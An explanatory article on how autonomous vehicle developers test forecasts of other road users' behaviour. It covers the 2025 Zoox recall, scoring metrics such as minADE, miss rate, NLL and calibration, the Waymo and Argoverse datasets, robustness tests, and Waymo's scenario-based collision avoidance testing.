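# How autonomous vehicle developers validate predictions of other road users' intentions

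## What is being predicted, and what it would mean to validate it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, without needing a human driver. Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Zoox, owned by Amazon, use such systems to run driverless taxis in American cities. The software has to estimate what nearby drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will do over the next few seconds before it can choose a path. A wrong estimate can cause a crash, so developers need evidence that the estimates are good enough to rely on. Engineers disagree about what that evidence should be, partly because they use "prediction" to mean several different things.

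An ordinary scene shows most of the difficulty. A robotaxi is travelling along a main road at just over 40 miles an hour when a car ahead edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. The car may pull out or stop and wait.

An empty Zoox robotaxi encountered this situation in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. It slowed and steered right, according to the insurance trade outlet Carrier Management (2025). The creeping car stopped to let it by, and the two collided. The crash injured nobody. Zoox later described the defect and its remedy to the federal regulator, NHTSA, in a *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025). Zoox wrote that its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into the lane.

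### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually divide driving into perception, prediction and planning, as Waymo (2024) did when describing its own system. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, speed and heading. In the driveway scene, the list would include one slow-moving passenger car at right angles to the road. Prediction takes the last few seconds of this data, usually with a map, and produces a trajectory forecast, which is a path of future positions or, more often, several paths with a probability for each. Planning then picks a path for the robotaxi that stays clear of other road users.

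Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a long survey of the field, write the middle step as

$$p(\hat{s}_{t+1,\,t+T_f}) = f(o_{t-T_h,\,t})$$

Here *o* stands for the observations of the past *T_h* seconds, *f* for the prediction model, and *ŝ* for the states of the other road users over the next *T_f* seconds. The *p* indicates that the output is a probability distribution over possible futures. A model can satisfy this formula without representing anything the driver in the driveway has in mind.

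### The path, the intention and the reason

Intent prediction is the system's estimate of what another road user is trying to do, such as turn, yield or cross. Within seconds, anyone with a camera can check where a car went, but nobody directly observes what its driver intended, even afterwards. The reason behind the intention also matters because it can affect what the driver does next. If one driver has stopped because she has seen the robotaxi and another has stopped in the same spot to look at a phone, they may do quite different things a second later.

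In *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020) distinguish precisely between predicting motion and estimating intention. They give each road user a physical state *x* (position, orientation, velocity) and an internal state *b* (goals, traits and picture of the surroundings). At each moment, the driver observes the scene and updates *b*, then takes an action based on *b* that moves the car to a new *x*. Motion prediction means inferring future values of *x*. Intention estimation and trait estimation each mean inferring part of the current *b*, where traits include skill, driving style, fatigue and distraction. A recording of traffic contains *x* but not *b*, and Brown and colleagues call the mental processes behind driving decisions "inherently unobservable".

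This complicates testing. Suppose the driver in the driveway meant to pull out, then noticed the robotaxi and braked. Software that had assigned a high probability to "pulls out" was right about the intention and wrong about the path. But the log shows a car that yielded, and an analyst who labels intentions by what cars did next will label this driver "yield". Nobody can tell from the Zoox filing, either, whether the driver changed their mind or never meant to go. A published accuracy figure for intentions can measure agreement with later motion or with an annotator's interpretation of the footage, neither of which is the intention itself.

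Research papers often don't distinguish predicting intentions from predicting motion. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025), a technical report on a general-purpose AI model for robots and cars, defines intent prediction as forecasting the future driving behaviour of surrounding traffic, which is motion prediction. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) distinguishes intention models, which commonly attach a manoeuvre label such as "lane change" to one chosen vehicle, from forecasting models, which predict the motion of several vehicles and leave the manoeuvre implicit. This is a useful distinction between kinds of output, but a camera can confirm a manoeuvre just as it can confirm motion.

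### Why extrapolation is not enough

The simplest predictor projects that everything will keep moving as it is now. For the car in the driveway, it gives a single prediction, that the car will keep creeping into the lane at the same speed. But a driver about to accelerate and a driver about to stop can look identical at that moment.

Wang and colleagues distinguish several sources of uncertainty. Intention uncertainty concerns where a person is heading or what task they are doing. Motion uncertainty concerns how they carry it out, since people with a fixed goal still vary in speed and path. More data will not remove either, but it can reduce what the survey calls epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when a vehicle meets a construction layout unlike any in its training data.

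A model that produces one path with a margin of error around it handles motion uncertainty but fails on intention uncertainty, because it tends to average the possible paths. Wang and colleagues give the example of a forecast halfway between turning right and going straight on. In the driveway example, the average of "pulls out" and "stays put" is a car that stops halfway across the lane, which matches neither intention. This is the reason for forecasting several paths, each with a probability.

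The probabilities matter as much as the paths. A 95% chance that the car will pull out justifies a sharper swerve by the planner than a 60% chance does. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur, and Wang and colleagues found that motion prediction researchers rarely check it. Zoox's phrase "inaccurately confident" describes a fault in the probability as well as in the path.

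Geometry also leaves out the context of a scene. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, compare two roads with similar free space ahead. One is a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane, and the other runs between a school and a waiting school bus just after lessons end, when a child may step out from between parked cars. An object list of only positions and speeds would give little warning of the child.

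People also react to the robotaxi. The driver in the driveway may take it as an invitation to pull out if the robotaxi slows, but she will probably wait if it holds its speed. The forecast and the vehicle's plan therefore depend on each other. Some researchers deal with this by making the vehicle's intended path an input to the predictor, as the method in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) does for all surrounding road users. Ullrich and colleagues report that forecasts conditioned on the vehicle's own plan lead to more aggressive behaviour, while forecasts that ignore it lead to more passive behaviour. For example, a planner has no reason to slow down if the driver is predicted to yield for every path it proposes.

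Conditioning forecasts on the robotaxi's plan also makes them harder to check. The robotaxi carries out only one plan, so the recording can be used to check only the forecast made for that plan. No log records what the driver would have done if the robotaxi had braked earlier. When several cars are in view, the forecasts also have to be consistent with each other. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* points out that predictions that are plausible individually can put two vehicles in the same piece of lane at once.

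### When one model predicts and plans

Since the driverless races that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2004, most developers have built perception, prediction and planning as separate modules. A separate predictor has defined inputs and outputs, so engineers can test or replace it on its own. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the move away from this design. Hand-built interfaces often failed in rare situations, and errors in perception passed to the later modules. Newer systems may use a single network to go from sensor data to driving actions, or pair a slow model that reasons in language with a fast planner.

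Waymo set out its own version in December 2025, in a post titled Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. A spokesperson told Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, that the company meant it as a technical account for the AI community and not as an answer to bad press. At the centre is what Waymo calls its Foundation Model, which works in two stages:

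- Two encoders read the scene. The Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and supports fast reactions. The Driving VLM, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes that call for general knowledge, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear.
- Both feed a World Decoder. This one component predicts what other road users will do, produces maps, generates the robotaxi's own path and supplies signals for checking that path.

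Waymo then trains "student" models, small enough to run on the vehicle, to reproduce the large ones. Its simulator and its automated critic of driving quality come from the same Foundation Model. In *ML at Waymo*, a slide by Tsui (2026), Waymo's head of machine-learning infrastructure, shows "driving actions" and "agent predictions" as outputs of the same decoder.

A tester can still read and score the forecast for the car in the driveway, but a good forecast could accompany a bad path for the robotaxi, or the reverse. The parts of the model also exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, and the path may depend on information in them that the forecast does not show. Ullrich and colleagues make a related point about safety approval. With separate modules, engineers can approve each against its interface and update one without reapproving the whole system.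 But once prediction and planning feed each other, the loop can produce unwanted behaviour even when every value that crosses the interface is within its limits.

Waymo accepts part of this criticism. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for fewer and larger models but rejects a black-box design that goes straight from pixels to steering. Waymo's vehicles carry a separate validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a backstop if the path risks a collision. This layer is a safeguard, but it doesn't test the forecast. To judge whether a path risks hitting the creeping car, it also needs some estimate of where that car will be. If it takes the estimate from the World Decoder, the same error could affect both the proposed path and the check on it.

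### What validation would have to show

Systems engineers distinguish verification from validation. In NASA's guidance for its engineers, verification shows that a product meets its requirements, the "shall" statements in the specification, while validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. For example, a requirement might be that the software shall issue at least two forecasts, ten times a second, for any car emerging from a driveway. Engineers could verify that on a test bench without learning whether the forecasts suit drivers in Las Vegas. A requirement to identify the driver's intention correctly would be harder to verify, because no one has the right answer to compare against. Validation has to rely on what people can observe, such as the other car's later motion, the robotaxi's own behavior, or crashes.

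The intended environment of an ADS, called its operational design domain, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its designers mean it to drive. Evidence gathered in one domain may not hold in another. Zoox relied on a limit of this kind after its crash. Within two days, simulation and analysis indicated that the fault arose only above 40 miles an hour. The company therefore resumed driverless driving in areas with lower maximum speeds and kept its faster Las Vegas routes closed until it had updated the software.

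Tests also differ in whether the system's output affects what happens next. An open-loop test compares forecasts with a recording, which the output can't change. The tester plays the driveway scene up to the moment when the car begins to creep, collects the forecast, and compares it with the seconds that followed. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on its forecasts, which changes the scene. The robotaxi brakes, the other driver (real or simulated) responds, the sensors pick up the changed scene, and the system makes its next forecast from there.

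Wang and colleagues criticize public benchmarks for sitting at two extremes. Some score forecasts in isolation, using cleaned-up inputs, while others score the final driving, with little evaluation of the forecasts. *Closing the Loop* (2025) examines whether gains on the first kind of benchmark carry over to the second. Terminology also varies. Waymo uses "open-loop simulation" for replays in which its own vehicle may swerve but the recorded traffic does not react, which is an intermediate case.

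### Who asks for the evidence

Three agencies matter most in the United States.

- **The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)** sets federal vehicle safety standards, receives crash and recall reports, and investigates defects.
- **The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)** investigates selected crashes and recommends changes, which it has no power to impose.
- **The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)** decides which companies may test and deploy driverless vehicles in the state, and can restrict them afterwards.

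Federal rules on driving behaviour are still being developed. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described work on them in July, and the federal rulemaking agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website includes a NHTSA plan for objective, repeatable tests of ADS competence.

California already requires more. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the developer of a light vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase and prepare a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use). The regulation requires test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent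 hazard'* (2026) reported that the DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard", after the company's cars had entered construction zones.

There are five main views about which evidence in a safety case deserves the most trust. Researchers who run forecasting benchmarks would score the forecasts against what people then did. Many test engineers would rather put the whole vehicle into staged or simulated conflicts and see whether it avoids a crash. Others distrust guesses about intention and would set bounds on what road users can reasonably be expected to do, then require the vehicle to stay safe as long as road users keep within them. A fourth group would count crashes over millions of miles on public roads and compare the rate with that of human drivers. Safety-assurance specialists want the developer to write down the whole argument, including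 its evidence and assumptions, and let outsiders look for flaws.

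## The case for scoring forecasts against what people then did

Eight seconds after a predictor issues an eight-second forecast, the vehicle's sensors have recorded where the other car went, so nobody has to label the correct answer by hand. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) note in *Argoverse 2*, the paper behind a widely used public dataset, that observed futures let researchers "self-label" their data. A fleet that tracks dozens of road users at a time therefore produces millions of tests, and a developer can run a new predictor through all of them before it controls a car.

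Comparing forecasts with what people then did provides more evidence than any other method. Crashes are too rare to show whether a new version of the software is better than the last, and a crash can result from late braking or a bad map as easily as from a bad forecast. A wrong forecast in a replay harms no one, and engineers can look for its cause in the predictor and its inputs. Scoring also lets rival teams compare their predictors on the same data. The Argoverse team had received more than 2,700 submissions from nearly 260 teams in earlier competitions when it designed its second dataset.

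People who hold this view can argue that if a company's forecasts often don't match what people go on to do, the company has little basis for saying that its vehicle understands traffic. They can make this argument without claiming that a good score proves a vehicle safe.

### Distance from the recorded path

The simplest scores measure distance. Let $s_t$ be the other car's actual position at step *t* of the forecast period, $\hat{s}^{(k)}_t$ its position on the *k*-th forecast path, and *T* the last step. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean gap over the whole path, and final displacement error (FDE) is the gap at the end:

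$$\text{ADE}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}^{(k)}_t - s_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE}_k = \lVert \hat{s}^{(k)}_T - s_T\rVert$$

A predictor that lists both "pulls out" and "stops" shouldn't lose marks for the one that didn't happen. Benchmarks therefore accept *K* paths, usually six, and score only the closest:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_k \text{ADE}_k \qquad\qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_k \text{FDE}_k$$

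Engineers can use these numbers to find out which inputs matter. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested simple neural networks on it. When they added the road map, the traffic signals and the interactions between road users as inputs, minADE for vehicles over eight seconds fell from 2.63 to 1.34 metres.

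minADE counts only the predicted path closest to the one actually taken, and Ettinger and colleagues found that it "artificially improves" as a model lists more paths. A planner doesn't benefit in the same way, because it has to act before anyone knows which path was closest. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) found that low displacement error did not imply better driving.

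The miss rate is the share of *N* cases in which even the closest path ends more than a distance δ from the truth:

$$\text{MR}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{minFDE}_K^{(i)} > \delta\right]$$

The miss rate counts a forecast that is wrong by 50 metres the same as one that is wrong by 5, so a few very large errors can't dominate the result. But it doesn't show how large the errors were.

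The choice of δ matters. Argoverse 2 uses 2 metres. A survey of traffic modelling, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), gives the same figure for Waymo's dataset, but Ettinger and colleagues describe separate limits for errors along a car's heading and across it. Those limits grow with the length of the forecast and shrink by up to half for slow road users. For a car moving at walking pace, an eight-second forecast can be 3 metres off along its heading and still count as correct. The creeping car in the driveway points straight at the robotaxi's lane, so a forecast that it would wait at the kerb could count as correct even if the car then blocked most of the lane.

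### Marking the probabilities

Best-of-*K* scores ignore the probabilities a predictor gives to its paths. Suppose it gives 90% to "pulls out" and 10% to "stops", and the car stops. If the "stops" path was accurate, minADE and minFDE are close to zero and the case doesn't count as a miss. The results would be the same if the predictor had given "stops" 50% or 90%.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes them into account:

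$$\text{NLL} = -\ln p(s_{1:T}\mid o)$$

Here *p* is the probability the forecast assigned to what the car really did, given the observations *o*. With just two outcomes, the 90/10 forecast gets a penalty of −ln 0.10 = 2.30 and a 50/50 forecast gets −ln 0.50 = 0.69. The penalty grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. In real forecasts *p* is a density over positions, so the score also depends on how widely the model spreads probability around each path. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on this score because it covers every aspect of a prediction.

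Argoverse 2 uses a compromise, Brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty based on the probability $p_{k^*}$ of the closest path:

$$\text{Brier-minFDE}_K = \text{minFDE}_K + (1 - p_{k^*})^2$$

If the "pulls out" path ended 10 metres from where the car stopped, the scores would be:

| Forecast (pulls out / stops) | minFDE | FDE of the likelier path | Brier penalty | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0 m | 10 m | 0.81 | 2.30 |
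| 50% / 50% | 0 m | tie | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% / 90% | 0 m | 0 m | 0.01 | 0.11 |

But one stop doesn't show that the 90/10 forecast was wrong, because events with a 10% probability do happen. If drivers in this position pull out nine times in ten, the 90/10 forecast has an average NLL of 0.33, well below the 0.69 of the 50/50 forecast. If they pull out only half the time, its average rises to 1.20. Over many cases, a predictor gets the lowest penalty by stating the true odds, which makes it hard to improve the score by misstating them.

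Calibration is a more direct check. A tester collects every case in which the predictor gave some probability *q* and counts how often the event followed. The predictor is calibrated if, for every *q*,

$$\Pr(\text{event}\mid \hat{p} = q) = q$$

A predictor that gives each of 1,000 cars a 90% chance of pulling out is calibrated at that level if 900 of them do. If only 600 do, it is overconfident, which is the kind of fault Zoox described in its recall. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a predictor could give every driver in every driveway the average rate of pulling out and be calibrated without helping to predict what the particular driver ahead will do.

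Leaderboard scores are weaker than this. In Brier-minFDE, complete confidence in the wrong path adds at most 1 to the score, the same as one metre of error. When there are more than two paths, exaggerating confidence can even lower the average penalty. If the true odds of three paths are 80%, 10% and 10%, a forecast that gives those odds has an average penalty of 0.194, while a forecast of 88%, 6% and 6% has one of 0.188.

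Waymo's main score, mean average precision (mAP), ranks forecasts by confidence. For each road user, it counts only the most confident path that matches what they did as correct, and treats the other paths as false alarms. It then averages over eight path shapes, so rare U-turns count as much as driving straight. Ettinger and colleagues present mAP as a measure of calibration, and it does penalize confident errors. But it depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. Cutting every score by a third would leave mAP unchanged, even though a planner might then brake quite differently.

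Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, don't require their model's confidence scores to add up to 1 because they think planners need only the relative ranking. That seems doubtful for a planner that has to weigh a hard swerve against a small chance of collision. Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026) are more cautious in *MoCAR*, saying that they evaluated their forecaster's scores for ranking, not as calibrated uncertainty, and that the scores' suitability for planning remains untested. This is a strange gap, since the field already has the recordings needed to check calibration.

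### Where the test scenes come from

Most driving is uneventful, so a predictor that assumed constant speed would do well on a random sample. The two main public datasets therefore contain selected scenes rather than a random sample.

Waymo's researchers defined events, such as two road users crossing paths within a certain time gap, and searched a far larger archive for matches, including merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and encounters between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. The resulting dataset contains about 103,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, from six American cities. *MotionLM* (2023), which describes a forecaster modelled on language models, reports 1.1 million training and test examples cut from these scenes, each with one second of history and eight seconds to predict. In a separate interactive test, forecasters must predict the joint future of two road users that the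 search identified as affecting each other.

Ettinger and colleagues also checked whether the selected pairs really interact. They had a model forecast one road user's motion twice, the second time with the other's actual future motion as input, and measured how much the forecast changed. The change exceeded a fixed threshold for 73% of pairs in the interactive set and 48% in the standard one. This is decent evidence that the search worked, although the test measures influence only through a model's forecasts.

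Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenes from six cities, each 11 seconds long. The first five seconds are history, and the remaining six are to be predicted. Its creators scored every track for how interesting it was, based on the type of road user, its motion, the complexity of the map, the surrounding traffic and its relation to the recording vehicle. The road user with the highest score in each scene became the "focal agent", the main one to predict.

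Selecting interesting scenes makes the tests harder and more useful, but a 13% miss rate on those scenes is not an estimate of the miss rate on an ordinary drive. A model that is calibrated on the benchmark could also be miscalibrated on the street, because drivers who edge out of driveways may pull out more often in the selected scenes. Argoverse 2 also scores only road users whom the sensors recorded for the full 11 seconds, which excludes a child who steps out from behind a parked car halfway through.

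The "actual" path used to score a forecast is itself an estimate. Waymo's comes from an offline system that tracks each object using sensor data from before and after every moment. On five recordings that people had relabelled, its errors were about as large as the differences between human labellers. That makes the tracks a good reference for scoring, but they also serve as the predictor's inputs, and software on the road has to work with noisier tracks.

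### How good the best forecasts are

Xu and colleagues compared leading single models on the Argoverse 2 test set in October 2026. The table adds BANet, the 2022 competition winner, from Wilson and colleagues' published leaderboard.

| Model | FDE of the top-ranked path | minFDE, best of six | Miss rate, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANet (2022) | 4.61 m | 1.36 m | 0.19 |
| DeMo (2024) | 3.74 m | 1.17 m | 0.13 |
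| DONUT (2025) | 4.06 m | 1.16 m | 0.14 |
| MoCAR (2026) | 4.08 m | 1.17 m | 0.13 |

The best of a model's six predicted paths now ends little more than a metre from the road user's actual position after six seconds, which is impressive. The path to which the model assigns the highest probability ends about 4 metres away. Most of the remaining difficulty is in identifying which path the road user will follow most closely, which counts for little in the headline scores. These models have also barely improved since 2024.

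Average scores can hide how much worse models do on harder manoeuvres. Xu and colleagues separated the 3,007 validation cases, about 12% of the total, in which the road user turned by at least 45 degrees. Three models missed 28% to 36% of these, compared with 12% or 13% of the rest.

Interactions between road users are even harder to forecast, and they are the situations in which a robotaxi most needs a forecast. On Waymo's 2024 benchmark for single road users, the leading models had miss rates of about 12%. The model that Zhou and colleagues built won Waymo's 2025 challenge for joint forecasts with a miss rate of 38%, meaning that in 38% of cases none of its six joint futures matched what people did. Waymo's own simple baseline missed 78%. Some increase over the single-user rate is inevitable, because a joint forecast fails if it is wrong about any one of the road users involved.

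Training causes part of the trouble. As Zhou and colleagues point out, each scene supplies only one real future. The usual method corrects only the predicted path closest to it, so the other five get little guidance and often end up as near-copies. Testing has the same limit. If the car in the driveway pulled out, the recording can't show whether the "stops" path was also plausible. Testers can judge the alternatives only across many similar scenes, which is another reason to measure calibration.

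### When observers supply the intention

Every score so far measures motion, but a few datasets try to label what the person wanted. The best known is PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation), a set of street recordings from Toronto that researchers at York University released in 2019. They showed people clips of a pedestrian, stopped each clip before the outcome, and asked whether the pedestrian wanted to cross. PIE stores the average answer as a number between 0 and 1 and separately records whether the pedestrian did cross.

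The first label is useful because it can disagree with the second. A displacement score treats a woman waiting at the kerb for a gap in traffic the same as a man waiting there for a friend, because neither moves. Observers may be able to tell them apart by where each is looking.

However, the labels record observers' judgements, not what the pedestrians said they intended. A label of 0.8 means that observers leaned towards "wants to cross", not that 80% of such people want to, so it can't serve as the true probability in a calibration test. A predictor that matches the labels also reproduces the observers' mistakes, and one that predicts intentions more accurately than the observers would score worse for disagreeing with them.

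Observers also disagree. In *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues asked five people per scene to mark every road user who influenced the driving of Waymo's recording vehicle. Of the road users whom anyone marked, 24% were marked by only one person. Judging influence is different from judging desire, but both require inferring what is in a mind that nobody can inspect.

### Changing what should not matter

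A predictor can score well for bad reasons, for instance by inferring the shape of the road from a row of parked cars. Roelofs and colleagues at Google and Waymo designed a test for this. They treated a road user as relevant if any of five labellers had marked it, which left 87% as irrelevant on average. They deleted the irrelevant ones and ran the forecasts again. The recording vehicle's real path stayed the same, so the forecast of that path should not have changed.

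Deletion hardly changed the average error. For one model, MultiPath++, minADE rose from 0.376 metres to 0.395. But the error in individual scenes changed much more, and in both directions, with deletion improving the forecast in 43% of scenes. The typical change in a single scene, ignoring its direction, was 0.141 metres, or 38% of the original error. Across all the models, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%, and in rare scenes the error changed by as much as 8 metres.

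Two features of the study's design weaken the result. The study tested only forecasts of the recording vehicle's own path, because the labels covered only that vehicle. It also deleted most of the traffic, which left the streets unusually empty. When the researchers removed only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change fell from 0.131 metres to 0.051.

Later work has tried to separate these effects. Jost and colleagues measured how much each surrounding road user helped or harmed a forecast by adding it to many different combinations of the others. A few road users improved the forecast and a larger number made it worse. The two effects nearly cancelled, so the models did only slightly better than if they had ignored surrounding traffic. Some of the harm may be bad luck. Taking a relevant car into account can lead a model to predict that a driver will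 probably stop, which worsens its score on the one occasion when the driver pulls out anyway. Jost and colleagues also found that the same model, retrained from a different random start, relied on different road users, which luck doesn't easily explain.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, used the 2022 labels in another way. From a pool of about 45,000 Waymo scenes, they held back the 15% with the largest number of irrelevant road users and trained predictors on a less crowded 70%. They then deleted the irrelevant road users from the held-back scenes and tested the predictors on those scenes. Miss rates for four neural networks rose by 26% to 34%. A naive predictor that received no data on the map or other traffic also got 12% worse. Deleting traffic can't have affected that predictor, so part of the neural networks' rise must come from the held-back scenes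 being harder.

Other testers alter the past path of the road user whose future they want to predict. *STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing predictors, searched for the most damaging changes of up to 1 metre. One model's error rose by about 34%, while the errors of two others, AutoBot and Wayformer, rose more than sixfold. These are worst cases, which ordinary sensor noise would seldom produce. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) raises a subtler objection. An altered past can leave a car in a position from which its recorded left turn is physically impossible. The predictor then scores worse for failing to forecast a turn that could no longer happen. The paper's remedy is to ensure that the recorded future remains feasible after the change.

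### New cities

Standard scores don't show how a predictor would do in a new city. Waymo assigned scenes to training or testing by date and vehicle, and Argoverse 2 split its scenes at random, so the test streets in both datasets are in the same cities as the training streets. Habits differ between cities. Wilson and colleagues note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit.

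Xu and colleagues tested four models trained on Argoverse 2 on the older Argoverse 1, without retraining them. DeMo and MoCAR had tied on Argoverse 2 with miss rates of 0.13. On the older data, DeMo's rose to 0.25 even though the forecasts covered only three seconds instead of six, while MoCAR's fell to 0.11. Models that tie on one benchmark can evidently differ widely in how well they transfer to another. But Argoverse 1 comes from Pittsburgh and Miami, which are among the six cities in Argoverse 2, so the models faced a new data format and a shorter history but not unfamiliar drivers. Navarro and colleagues include a split that holds back unusual road layouts, which tests how models handle new geometry but not new local habits.

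A developer can do better with its own recordings. If it sends cars with human drivers to a new city before launch, each trip produces forecasts and, seconds later, a record of what people did. The developer could measure miss rates and calibration separately for that city, and check whether vehicles given a 90% chance of pulling out do so about 90% of the time in Boston as well as in Phoenix.

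## The case for testing the whole vehicle in staged conflicts

A developer whose forecasts are well calibrated in Boston may still not know whether its robotaxi would stop in time when a driver there runs a red light. The forecast might be right but the braking late, or the sensors might detect the other car half a second later than a person would. Engineers who favour conflict testing treat the forecast as one component among many. They put the complete system into situations where someone else behaves badly, record whether it hits anyone and how hard, and compare the result with what a good human driver would have done.

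In a staged conflict, testers don't have to work out whether a driver in a driveway intends to pull out. They have her pull out and judge the robotaxi by its response. A robotaxi with mediocre forecasts could pass if it habitually slowed near driveways, and people who favor this kind of testing would see nothing wrong with that.

### Building a scenario library

A scenario library is a collection of traffic situations that a developer uses to test each software release. Crash records are the obvious first source, but police reports seldom include the exact movements before impact, and many minor crashes are never reported to the police. Studies of everyday driving fill some of the gap. In SHRP2, the largest public American study of this kind, more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors. A company's own fleet logs add examples of local driving habits, and experts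 write scenarios that could happen on the roads but haven't been recorded, such as a conflict at a light-rail crossing.

Engineers then describe each situation with variables. For a car that pulls out of a driveway, these include its acceleration, the robotaxi's speed, the gap between them and whether a parked van hides the car. Ten variables with ten values each would give ten billion combinations, so developers pick representative ones.

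To estimate how much harm a vehicle would do per mile, a developer also has to weight the scenarios:

$$R = \sum_i f_i\, p_i\, h_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how often situation *i* arises per mile, $p_i$ is the chance that the vehicle collides in it, and $h_i$ is the expected harm if it does. Without $f_i$, fixing a conflict that a driver meets once in a lifetime would count as much as fixing one that happens every week. But $f_i$ is hardest to measure for rare, violent conflicts.

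Waymo's test library does not account for how often each conflict occurs. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that the library is meant to represent the skills a vehicle needs in its operational design domain, not to predict a crash rate. Waymo accounts for severity separately, by counting likely serious injuries.

### What coverage can mean

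Developers often claim that a library "covers" a domain. At most, this means that every type of conflict on their list has tests, at speeds and on road layouts found in that domain. People wrote the list, so the library has no tests for types of conflict they haven't seen or imagined.

Before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo compared its library of staged conflicts with events from road driving. Staff reviewed 419 events in which a safety driver had taken over and a later simulation produced a collision initiated by another road user. The library had no match for 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways "in novel ways". Waymo's engineers had certainly considered something as ordinary as a car leaving a driveway, but the library still lacked some of the ways drivers do it.

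Waymo added the missing scenarios, and Kusano and colleagues take the result as a sign that the library already held most of what happens on the road. That is fair, but the paper doesn't report a more useful figure, the share of the next batch of events that was missing from the expanded library. If that share kept falling with later batches, outsiders would have some reason to think that the library was nearing completion.

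### How Waymo runs the test

Waymo has developed its Collision Avoidance Testing since 2016. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents it as one of several scenario-based programmes. The testing covers only conflicts that someone else starts and that require urgent braking or swerving. Separate tests cover sensor failures and other faults in the vehicle.

The engineers begin with a fixed vocabulary for road users, their starting and ending positions, manoeuvres, signals and road features. They combine the terms, remove combinations that can't occur in the domain or can't lead to a conflict, and check the rest against crash data. For a new city, they start from the existing library and look for how the city differs. Waymo's cars encountered eight or nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and central Phoenix as in suburban Chandler, Arizona,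 so the team added scenes such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd and another jumping from the back of a double-parked truck.

Next, drivers act out many of the conflicts on a closed track, at safe distances, while an instrumented car records them. Engineers can later shift the other car's position or speed in the recording to make the conflict urgent. They use mannequins when a person would be at risk, and simulate the whole scene when the speeds are too high or the track lacks the right intersection.

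The scenarios also have to separate good driving from bad. A scenario is little use for comparison if a competent human would always avoid the crash or never could. Waymo runs its model of a human driver with several response times and checks whether the collision rates differ significantly within each group of scenarios. If they don't, the team adds scenarios. The check uses only the human model's results, so it can't bias the library towards scenarios that Waymo's software handles well.

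But a library built on Waymo's principle contains relatively few easy scenes, and software can fail in those too. In the Las Vegas crash, the creeping car stopped, and an attentive driver would probably have got past it without trouble, so the library might contain few scenes like that one. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge this gap and use other methods to fill it, including replaying recorded drives with new software.

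The candidate software then drives every scenario in simulation. Perception, prediction and planning all run, on recorded or synthetic sensor data, and the simulator slows each module to the 95th percentile of its running time on the road. It counts two things:

- Collisions, meaning any contact with another road user, except when the robotaxi is stationary or the impact is only to its rear.
- Serious injury events, meaning collisions in which the estimated probability of serious injury to someone reaches a threshold. The threshold is 5% between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

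To pass, the software must do at least as well as the human model on both measures in each of 35 groups of related conflicts. It must also do so across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists combined. Good results with cars therefore can't make up for bad ones with cyclists. Within a group, though, the software may do worse than the model in individual scenarios.

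Before each launch, the team repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track does. The track runs need soft targets that a car can safely hit, such as dummy pedestrians and cyclists, so they don't directly check conflicts with other vehicles, which made up 52% of the library.

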